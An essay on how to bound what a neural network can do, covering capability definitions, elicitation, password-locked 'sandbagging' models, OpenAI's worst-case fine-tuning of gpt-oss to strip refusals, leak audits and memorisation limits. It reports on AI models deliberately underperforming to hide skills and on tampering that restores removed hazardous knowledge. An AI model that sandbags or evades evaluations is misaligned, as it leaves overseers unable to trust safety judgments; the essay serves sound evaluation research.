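# Establishing upper bounds on a neural network's capabilities by inspecting its weights

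## What it means to say that a network cannot do something

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts repeatedly until the program's output fits a large body of examples. An upper bound on the network's capabilities is a statement that nobody, using it within stated limits, can get it to perform a given task above a given level. People usually find out what a network can do by running it, which works well for discovering abilities but poorly for ruling them out. The alternative is to inspect how many weights the network contains, how the program arranges them, how much computation went into setting them, and what they compute.

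Developers want such bounds so that they can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. Regulators have to decide whether to believe that argument when it comes from a company with a product to release. Similarly, an AI system that relies on another's output may need a bound on what the other could have done to it.

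### A small model and its parts

The example throughout is Gemma 3 1B, a language model small enough for a phone or a laptop. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it has about one billion weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers learned during training. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.0 gigabytes.

The weights have meaning only within an architecture, the fixed plan of operations that uses them. Gemma's architecture is a transformer, a stack of layers in which "attention" steps carry information between positions in a text and other steps transform each position separately. Text enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. Gemma's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits numbers into digits, so 4731 becomes four tokens. A table holding 302 million of the weights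 turns each token into a list of roughly 1,150 numbers. The other 698 million weights are in the layers, which transform those lists in sequence. The network then produces a score for every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token.

After each forward pass, a sampling rule outside the network picks a token and appends it to the text, which the model reads in the next pass. The model can therefore work through a problem before it answers by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

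Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 1B on two trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP), by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. This figure excludes the compute used by the teacher model whose predictions Gemma learned to match. Fine-tuning trains the finished weights further, usually on far less data, and changes their values without changing the architecture.

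### Stating the claim

"Gemma 3 1B cannot multiply large numbers" is too loose to be either true or false. A version that someone could prove or refute needs a task *T*, a level *s* and a set of conditions *C*, where *C* lists every permitted way of using the model. If *W* stands for the weights in their architecture, and *S* for the score that a particular use *u* achieves on the task, the claim is

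$$\max_{u \in C} S_T(W, u) < s$$

In words, the best score over every permitted use is below *s*.

The task needs a set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. For multiplication, the questions might be all pairs of four-digit numbers, with credit only for a product in which every digit is right. A bound on test performance applies to the real activity only to the extent that the test resembles it.

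The definition needs a level because it is almost always false that a language model will never give the right answer. Before any sampling rule trims the unlikely tokens, the model gives every token a probability above zero, so the right answer always has some chance of appearing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model that picks every token at random. It will eventually produce any given text, yet almost no interesting claim of ability is true of it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines both "can" and "cannot" by the probability of success under a fixed computing budget. A task counts as out of reach below a tiny threshold ε and as reliably solvable above a much higher threshold δ, and many tasks fall between the two. The right level depends on how often a user may try. A thousand independent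 attempts turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into a 63% chance of at least one success, which is enough for a user who can recognise a success, so *C* should include the number of attempts.

Drawing on the philosophical literature on human abilities, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture alone. They treat the tokenizer, prompt, sampling rule, content filters and external tools as background conditions, just as the lighting in a room can affect whether someone spots a forged vase without being part of their ability to spot it. They take the standard view among practitioners to be that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions.

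Harding and Sharadin think this view is too generous, because a model can succeed by accident. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. They count only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. One test they propose is to check whether the answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording does, as it should if the model is adding.

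An upper bound doesn't need this refinement. If no permitted use scores above *s*, even by luck or by memorised answers, it doesn't matter what would have explained a success. The example does show, though, that in the definition of *C* the use *u* has to be a method that someone fixes before seeing the questions. If users could write a new prompt for each question, they could put the answer in the prompt, and any model able to copy text would score 100% on everything.

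Fine-tuning is harder to fit into the definition. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because its weights differ, and they allow only that success after a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. For safety, this leaves out too much, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can retrain them. It seems better to count further training as a permitted use of the network, up to a fixed number of examples or FLOP. The limit is needed because enough training makes the original weights irrelevant, and the bound then applies only to the architecture.

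### Four conditions, four answers

Whether a network can multiply depends greatly on *C*. The strictest condition allows only one forward pass, in which each layer runs once and the model cannot write down partial products. Experimenters approximate this condition by forbidding written steps, so the model must start giving the answer immediately, with one pass per digit. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models this way. Gemma 4 E2B, a later small member of the Gemma family, got 40% of products right for pairs of two-digit numbers, 2.6% for pairs of three-digit numbers, and 0.8% when one number had three digits and the other had four.

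The second condition lets the model write before answering. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that the much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 67.5% when forced to answer directly and 95.8% when prompted to reason in writing. The weights were the same in both cases, so treating the direct-answer score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by 28 points.

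When a network can use tools, part of the work happens outside it. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, gave arithmetic problems to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, under a prompt that allowed it either to calculate for itself or to call a calculator. They trained it to imitate a model with 8 billion parameters, which called the calculator in only 7.2% of its outputs. As a side effect of one training method, the small model came to call the calculator for nearly every problem, and its accuracy rose to almost 100%, above the larger model's. Copies trained by other methods had the same calculator but used it less and scored substantially lower. Training changed the weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding a tool, but the model mostly learned a habit of calling the calculator, which did the arithmetic. A bound on what the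 network computes internally would not have predicted this result.

Further training can take a network from failing a task completely to doing it almost perfectly. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, to multiply two nine-digit numbers. It scored 0% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 100% after fine-tuning on worked solutions with the steps written out. They then kept training it while deleting the written steps from the examples a few tokens at a time. Once no steps were left and the model had to answer directly, it scored 99%.

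Each of these figures comes from a separately fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small, so they describe three sets of weights in one architecture. The copies that scored 0% and 99% both answered without written steps, so the 0% reflects that copy's weights and training, not a limit of the architecture. Whether GPT-2 Small "can" multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps depends on whether *C* includes a training run on the 808,000 examples that Deng and colleagues used.

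These conditions are nested, so a bound that holds for a wide set of uses also holds for every narrower set within it. A bound that covers only direct answers may not hold once the model can write before answering, call a program or be retrained. Proofs tend to be easiest for narrow sets of uses, but people who worry about misuse care about the wide ones.

### "Some" and "all"

One demonstration that *some* permitted use reaches the level *s* is enough to show that a model has a capability, even if nobody knows why it worked, provided it covers enough questions to exclude luck. To show that the model lacks the capability, one has to show that *all* permitted uses fall short, including uses nobody has thought of.

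Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the ways a network can be used. Gemma 3 1B, for example, accepts texts of up to about 32,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000, so it has more than 10^170,000 possible inputs. Changing the sampling rule or the weights adds more uses.

Under the protocol that Harding and Sharadin propose for evaluating models, an evaluator tries several sets of background conditions, but a verdict of inability requires that there be *no* set in which the model reliably succeeds. Failure under several sets does not establish failure under all of them, and running the model a few more times does not change that. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a related point by calling a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis, since an ambiguous wording or a misread answer could explain it.

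A test can cover every question without covering every way of using a model. Bolton and colleagues gave their models all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but they used only one bare prompt format and always took the most likely token. Their 40% for Gemma 4 E2B therefore covers every question of that size, but only under that prompt format and sampling rule.

Not all uses of a network go through the prompt. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. For part of training, the models drew the wrong picture when prompted but the right one when the researchers altered values inside the network during the computation. These were toy models, and the same may not hold at scale. But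 anyone with a copy of the weights can intervene in this way, so for an openly released model such interventions belong in *C*.

A property that stays the same however a network is used could support a claim about all its uses. Gemma, for example, has the same number of weights and layers whatever the prompt. If a limit follows from either number, it applies to untried prompts as well as tried ones. Whether useful limits follow from these numbers is a separate question, and the arguments for such limits vary considerably in strength.

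### Three strengths of evidence

Some bounds have proofs that rest on no unproved mathematics, so no later discovery will overturn them. For example, Gemma 3 1B's weights occupy 16 billion bits. They cannot store 20 billion random bits so that all of them can be recovered, because there are fewer possible weight files than possible messages of 20 billion bits. This bound applies only if the data are recovered from the weights, and not from the prompt or a database that the model can search.

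Other bounds are theorems that rest on a conjecture. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, relies heavily on such theorems because it is very hard to prove outright that a problem has no quick solution. A typical theorem shows that if a network of a given shape could solve a given problem in one pass, then two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different would be the same. The bound is therefore as credible as the belief that the two classes differ. If someone refuted that conjecture, the proof would still be correct, but the bound would no longer follow from it.

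The remaining bounds are observed regularities, patterns that have held in every case examined so far but that nobody has derived from anything firmer. Such a pattern can reflect the training method rather than a limit of the architecture, as multiplication again shows. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer transformer that was trained in the standard way to multiply four-digit numbers and got less than 1% right. A twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when it was trained with written steps that were gradually deleted. It also reached perfect accuracy without written steps when the researchers added a training signal that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sum. Standard training had been getting stuck, and the model never learned to produce the middle digits of the product correctly.

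Other papers also report exceptions to this pattern. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models that had seen worked solutions in only a small share of their training examples stayed near 0% accuracy on multiplication, then rose to 100% after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of digits. When the problem is laid out as a two-dimensional grid, an architecture that repeats one local step needs only 321 parameters to multiply. This shows that the failures of transformers were poor evidence about how large a network the task requires, though it does not make Gemma, which has a different architecture, any better at arithmetic.

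Larger models tend to do better, but there are exceptions at small scale. In the tests by Bolton and colleagues, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters got 60.8% of all the products right, while one with 2 billion got 56.4%.

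## Behavioural testing and the meaning of a failed attempt

Because a failed test covers only some of the permitted uses, evaluators try to get closer to the best possible score by rewording the prompt, sampling many answers, supplying tools and finally retraining the model. Researchers call this elicitation. Each success raises the lower bound on what the model can do. It is much less clear whether a long run of failures can ever serve as an upper bound.

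### From prompts to fine-tuning

Prompting takes the least effort of any step. An evaluator can ask the model to reason in writing, or put a few worked examples before the question. Details that should be irrelevant can also affect the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

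The value of repeated sampling depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. In a hacking exercise where the goal is to find a secret string, a program can check every attempt, so evaluators report pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* tries. If there is no way to check, evaluators can take the most common of *k* answers, but that helps only if the model's errors are more scattered than its correct answers.

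Testers then give the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, usually with scaffolding, which is software around the model that keeps notes, divides up the work and retries failed steps.

The last step is fine-tuning, either by reinforcement learning or by training the model to imitate correct demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed how much this step can add in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with a Llama model that got 70% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and applied eight methods for removing such knowledge. The method they rated best lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. None of five kinds of adversarial prompt raised the score above 28%, so an evaluator who had only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering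 with the weights or internal values brought the score back to 66%.

Fine-tuning generally beat the best prompts in these experiments, so Che and colleagues suggest using it as a conservative estimate of what undiscovered prompts could achieve. Fine-tuning can work even without the right answers to train on. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on another language model's guesses at private facts that direct questions no longer retrieved. This recovered 6 to 21 percentage points more of the facts.

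### Models with a known hidden skill

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose hidden skills they knew. They trained each model to perform well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password. Such models are also a crude stand-in for models that underperform on purpose, or "sandbag". Sandbagging would make a failed test even weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill.

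Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the experimenters had locked them with different passwords.

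Locked models trained on demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their score with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill, but it needs some successes to reward. A model locked into imitating Pythia-1B was so bad at mathematics that it rarely succeeded, and a model locked into emitting random tokens never improved. These limitations are serious when testing for skills beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations.

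The locks may have been unusually easy to undo because fine-tuning had added them to models that were already trained. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to be locked from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. A skill that a model has never had reason to use might be even harder to elicit than one locked in either way.

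Later results are mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) restored the full performance of its locked models by training them on one correct demonstration, although the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) was less successful with two locked Mistral models. They reached only 28% and 18% after fine-tuning of all their weights, but 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better on a Mistral model whose skill the developers had suppressed in another way, which reached 58% after fine-tuning and 27% with five examples.

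An evaluator who goes straight to fine-tuning may therefore get a lower score than a decent prompt would have given. A serious attempt to find the model's maximum score has to include methods that take little effort, such as prompting, as well as those that take more.

Even when fine-tuning succeeds, it can be unclear whether it uncovered a skill or taught one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent skill and an absent one can look the same in a model's behaviour. They propose measuring how much information training puts into the weights. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example and subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples:

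$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the *i*-th example, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before the model learns from it, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. If errors are measured in bits, the sum is the amount of generalisable information the model absorbed. A large improvement from very few bits would suggest that most of the skill was already there. For an upper bound that permits retraining, whether the skill was already there or was learned in retraining matters less than how much retraining is needed.

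### OpenAI's search for the ceiling

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the most ambitious published attempt to raise the lower bound on a model's capabilities towards their maximum. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 with weights that anyone can download, the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

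They began by rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals nearly to zero. This alone changed some results substantially. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After this training, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web, asked it specialist questions, and had it look for deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. Taking the most common of many answers did not help.

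Cybersecurity gains were small. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, or choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, added no more than four points. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases. On simulated networks, which required chaining many steps, it scored zero without hints. They estimated, by extrapolating from repeated attempts, that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional exercises.

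Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 model on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already classed o3 as below its "High" risk threshold. This comparison contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. But the scores are lower bounds on the model's capabilities, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may underestimate them. Their training dataset was small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolding was simple. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so gpt-oss's capabilities were better elicited than those of the models it was compared with.

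### The statistics of zero successes

Suppose a model fails 300 independent trials in a row. If its true success rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*.

If users can retry, the evaluator needs a much tighter bound than 1%. The evaluator would need about 28,000 trials without a success to show that 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing one.

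The larger problem is that the 1% bounds only the average success rate over some distribution of questions, prompts and sampling choices, and the calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from that distribution. Three hundred runs of one question would support a claim only about that question. The average can also be near zero even if the success rate on some prompts is near 100%. For example, a password-locked model could fail on 300 ordinary prompts, giving a valid bound for ordinary prompts, while someone with the password succeeds nearly every time.

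*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves theorems about how hard it is to guarantee non-leakage, and also measures how often a sample of prompts misses a leak that exists. Feng and Stiller planted made-up 16-character secrets in two Qwen3 models by fine-tuning, then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. Eight choices for each of four parts of a prompt gave 4,096 prompts per secret, few enough to try them all. Of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, 30 leaked the secret for at least one prompt and 18 for none.

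They then calculated what an auditor would have found by testing 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random. If *w* prompts leak, the probability of missing all of them is

$$\binom{4096-w}{256} \Big/ \binom{4096}{256}$$

On average, the auditor would miss every leak in about 12 of the 30 leaking cases (41%). Most of these misses come from 13 cases in which no more than seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to test 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. The statistical bound is correct here, but after 256 clean tests it still allows for up to 46 leaking prompts among the 4,096 at 95% confidence.

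In the same figures, 30 of the 48 cases, or 63%, leak. All 18 safe cases pass the audit, and so do 12 of the leaking ones on average. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a leak from 63% to about 41%, which is real evidence of safety but far from a guarantee.

Feng and Stiller tried a rule that favoured prompts similar to those that had already caused leaks. It found far more leaking prompts per case, but typically still missed every leak in 43% of the cases, because it could not guide the search until one prompt had succeeded. In a separate experiment, an automated prompt search improved with more queries, failing to recover 82% of secrets after 16 queries each and 51% after 256.

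Even the complete check covered only its own 4,096 prompts. The automated search, which could write prompts outside that set, recovered one secret that the complete check had found safe. The result for that secret also changed when Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, apparently because of small differences in how the computer carried out the calculation. A precise bound would therefore have to specify how the calculation is carried out.

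### What an inability argument assumes

Developers need to use results like these to decide whether to release a model. Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument into six premises, paraphrased in the table.

| Premise | Does it rest on elicitation? |
|---|---|
| Testers have identified the ways in which an unrestricted model could cause unacceptable harm | No, on foresight about threats |
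| A model that fails the chosen test tasks could not carry out those plans | No, on the choice of tasks |
| The model fails the test tasks even after fine-tuning | Yes, directly |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant skills | Yes, directly |
| The model will remain incapable while it is in use, despite learning or modification | Partly, because users may find better methods later |
| The testers are competitive with users, and with the model itself, at finding harmful strategies | Partly, because strategies include new scaffolding |

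The locked-model experiments test the fourth premise and support it only under certain conditions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge several ways it could fail. The model might be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, the training might get stuck, or there might be too little data. They regard supervised fine-tuning as the best available method, and count failed reinforcement learning as weaker evidence because reinforcement learning does not directly encourage a model to explore.

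Developers have accordingly been cautious in their recent statements. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty" for the later Mythos 5.1, and kept the biological safeguards on the public version. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence as an outsider and noted that the newest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from a system card published in May.

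While its Astra model was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Demonstrated successes can be enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but concluding that it has not depends on expert judgment about failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

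### Safety margins and diminishing returns

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that evaluators need a safety margin, not certainty, just as engineers build a margin into a bridge instead of testing it under every possible load. Clymer and colleagues suggest creating this margin by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If a model fails even those, the evaluator can have underestimated it considerably and still be right that it cannot do the dangerous version. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch an argument with an explicit buffer. The buffer allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus further training with more than 10% of the original compute, and the argument expires when the buffer runs out. For Gemma 3 1B, 10% would be about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

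Evaluators can also measure how much additional effort raises the score. If ten times as many attempts, a better tool and a month of fine-tuning each add only a point or two, it seems unlikely that slightly more effort would add fifty. The small gains in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are evidence of this kind. Wallace and colleagues also attributed the failures partly to the model mismanaging its time, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. An explanation makes a low score more believable, but this one also suggests problems that better scaffolding might fix.

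Failed tests are evidence that a model lacks a capability, and for weak models the evidence can be very strong. Clymer and colleagues reasonably give GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But when further elicitation stops improving a model's performance, the cause can be the elicitation method rather than a limit of the model. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, password-locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers levelled off well below the performance they were known to be capable of. In the multiplication experiments by Deng and colleagues, the results of ordinary fine-tuning likewise did not indicate what training on written steps would achieve.

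A plateau is more convincing when several quite different methods reach it, and when the same methods have recovered known hidden skills from similar models. Even then, the gap between the plateau and the danger threshold has to be larger than the likely error. In the tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, the choice between fine-tuning and a five-example prompt changed scores by about 30 points. An error of that size would hardly matter for GPT-2, but it could reverse the conclusion for a model close to the threshold. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for highly capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

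## Parameter count as a limit on stored information

No elicitation method can extract more information from a file of weights than the file contains. Parameter count therefore gives an upper bound on that information without any testing.

### The counting bound

Suppose a network has *N* parameters of *b* bits each. Every bit is 0 or 1, so there are $2^{Nb}$ possible weight files. Now fix the architecture and a method of reading data out, such as prompting with "key number 1", "key number 2" and so on and always taking the most likely token. Each weight file then produces exactly one list of answers, so the network can reproduce at most $2^{Nb}$ different lists, however anyone trains it. There are $2^K$ possible lists of *K* random bits. If *K* is larger than *Nb*, most lists have no weight file that produces them, and the chance that a randomly drawn list has one is at most

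$$\frac{2^{Nb}}{2^{K}} = 2^{Nb-K}$$

A model with a billion 16-bit parameters, about the size of Gemma 3 1B, can store at most 16 gigabits in its weights. It therefore cannot reproduce all of a set of 200 million random encryption keys of 128 bits, a common length, because the set contains 25.6 gigabits of information.

The model can get at most about 63% of the keys right. Someone who had the weights, a list marking which keys the model got wrong, and the correct values of the keys it got wrong could reconstruct the whole set, so these three things together must contain at least 25.6 gigabits. The list takes one bit per key, or 0.2 gigabits, so the weights and the correct values must supply the other 25.4 gigabits.

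Fine-tuning does not weaken this bound, because it only replaces one of the $2^{Nb}$ files with another. But the count has to include any parameters a user adds. Many people fine-tune a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and it might have been able to store more.

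The argument also assumes that the architecture was fixed before anyone drew the keys. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that a programmer could otherwise write one particular dataset into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. The argument applies only to incompressible data, meaning data with no description shorter than the data themselves. A billion digits of π, for example, look random but are compressible, because a short program can generate them.

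### How much trained networks store

With 100 million keys instead of 200 million, the total is 12.8 gigabits, and the counting bound no longer rules out success. But the network would have to store an average of 12.8 bits of key in each 16-bit parameter, and networks trained in experiments store far less.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Excluding the name, each person's details contained about 47.6 bits of information. They trained language models from scratch on short biographies containing these facts, then used the models' prediction errors to calculate how many bits each model had stored. For example, the more probability a model assigned to the correct birthday, the more of that information it had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored slightly more than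 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter held for models of very different depths and widths. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the models therefore stored a quarter of the information that the counting bound allows.

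In the later paper *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained exactly 704 bits. They added sequences until the total a model had memorised stopped rising, at about 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 for those trained in 32-bit. Doubling the number of bits in each weight doubles the counting bound, but here it raised the measured capacity by only 9%.

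The measured capacity depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. That model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets.

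The counting bound has to include the parameters in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, as well as those in the layers. Basareh and colleagues report that the layers hardly had to grow as the number of facts grew. With 49,920 facts, the layers contained just 4,617 parameters. If they stored all the facts, each would have to hold about 150 bits, which is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can. But 99% of the network's parameters were in the table, which gained a row for every new name. In Gemma 3 1B, the table makes up about 30% of the parameters.

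The next table converts these figures into the number of 128-bit keys that a billion parameters could hold.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Keys in a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound, 16-bit weights | 16 | 125 million |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit training | 3.5 | 27 million |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | 2.04–2.19 | 16–17 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 million |
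| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78–0.83 | 6 million |

At any of the measured capacities, the network could not come close to storing 100 million keys. This conclusion is weaker than the one about 200 million keys, because only the first row is a theorem. The other rows record what particular training runs achieved. Morris and colleagues note that training is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights, so they were measuring a lower bound on capacity. Training choices also have a large effect. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only two settings, as earlier experimenters had, the models needed many more parameters to store the same facts. Still, storing 100 million keys would require 12.8 bits per parameter, more than three times the average that Morris and colleagues measured for 16-bit weights.

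Even the measured limits are high compared with the amount of knowledge in real text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They put those sources at about 20 billion words containing under 14 billion bits of knowledge. If that ratio is roughly right, a 200,000-word textbook contains at most 140,000 bits, which 70,000 parameters could store. The size of a modern language model is therefore very unlikely to rule out knowledge of any single specialised subject.

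How much a model stores about a subject depends mostly on how training allocated its capacity. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and the models stored 20 times less of the useful material, which they had seen 100 times, than they would have without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced that gap to a factor of two. So a model can store little about a subject while having plenty of capacity to learn it, and a bound that permits retraining has to include that capacity.

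### Estimating size from what a model recalls

Many developers do not publish parameter counts, and some researchers have tried to estimate them from how many facts a model can recall. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from facts that almost every model gets right to the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. The answers are meant to be impossible to work out by reasoning. After removing ambiguous questions, Li tested 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

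The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). The same fit can be used to estimate a model's unknown parameter count from its test score, with a 90% prediction interval from about one third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

Some of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. Among the 41 such models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the parameters active for each token (R² = 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar result in controlled experiments, where models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. A storage limit for a mixture of experts should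 therefore use the total parameter count.

Estimates for individual models are unreliable. An early version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the scoring rule in the paper differed from the one in the code, and that the estimates changed a lot with the penalty for wrong answers. In Li's reply, one version of the calibration gave GPT-5.5 either 7.8 or 2.6 trillion parameters, depending on whether negative scores within a level counted as zero. Li conceded that the paper should have reported a range. The revised version drops the penalty and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

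*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it continues famous texts, rather than how well it answers quiz questions. The model is given fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and must predict the next word. For 19 models that use all their parameters on every token, the combined score tracked size closely (R² = 0.95), and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size when Nikolić left that model out of the calibration. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gives only minimum sizes, which were all correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

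The two methods' estimates can differ by an order of magnitude. For one of OpenAI's Mini models, Nikolić gives a minimum of 12 billion parameters, while Li's method gave 137 billion. Both figures could be correct, since 12 billion is only a minimum, but it is too loose to be of much use.

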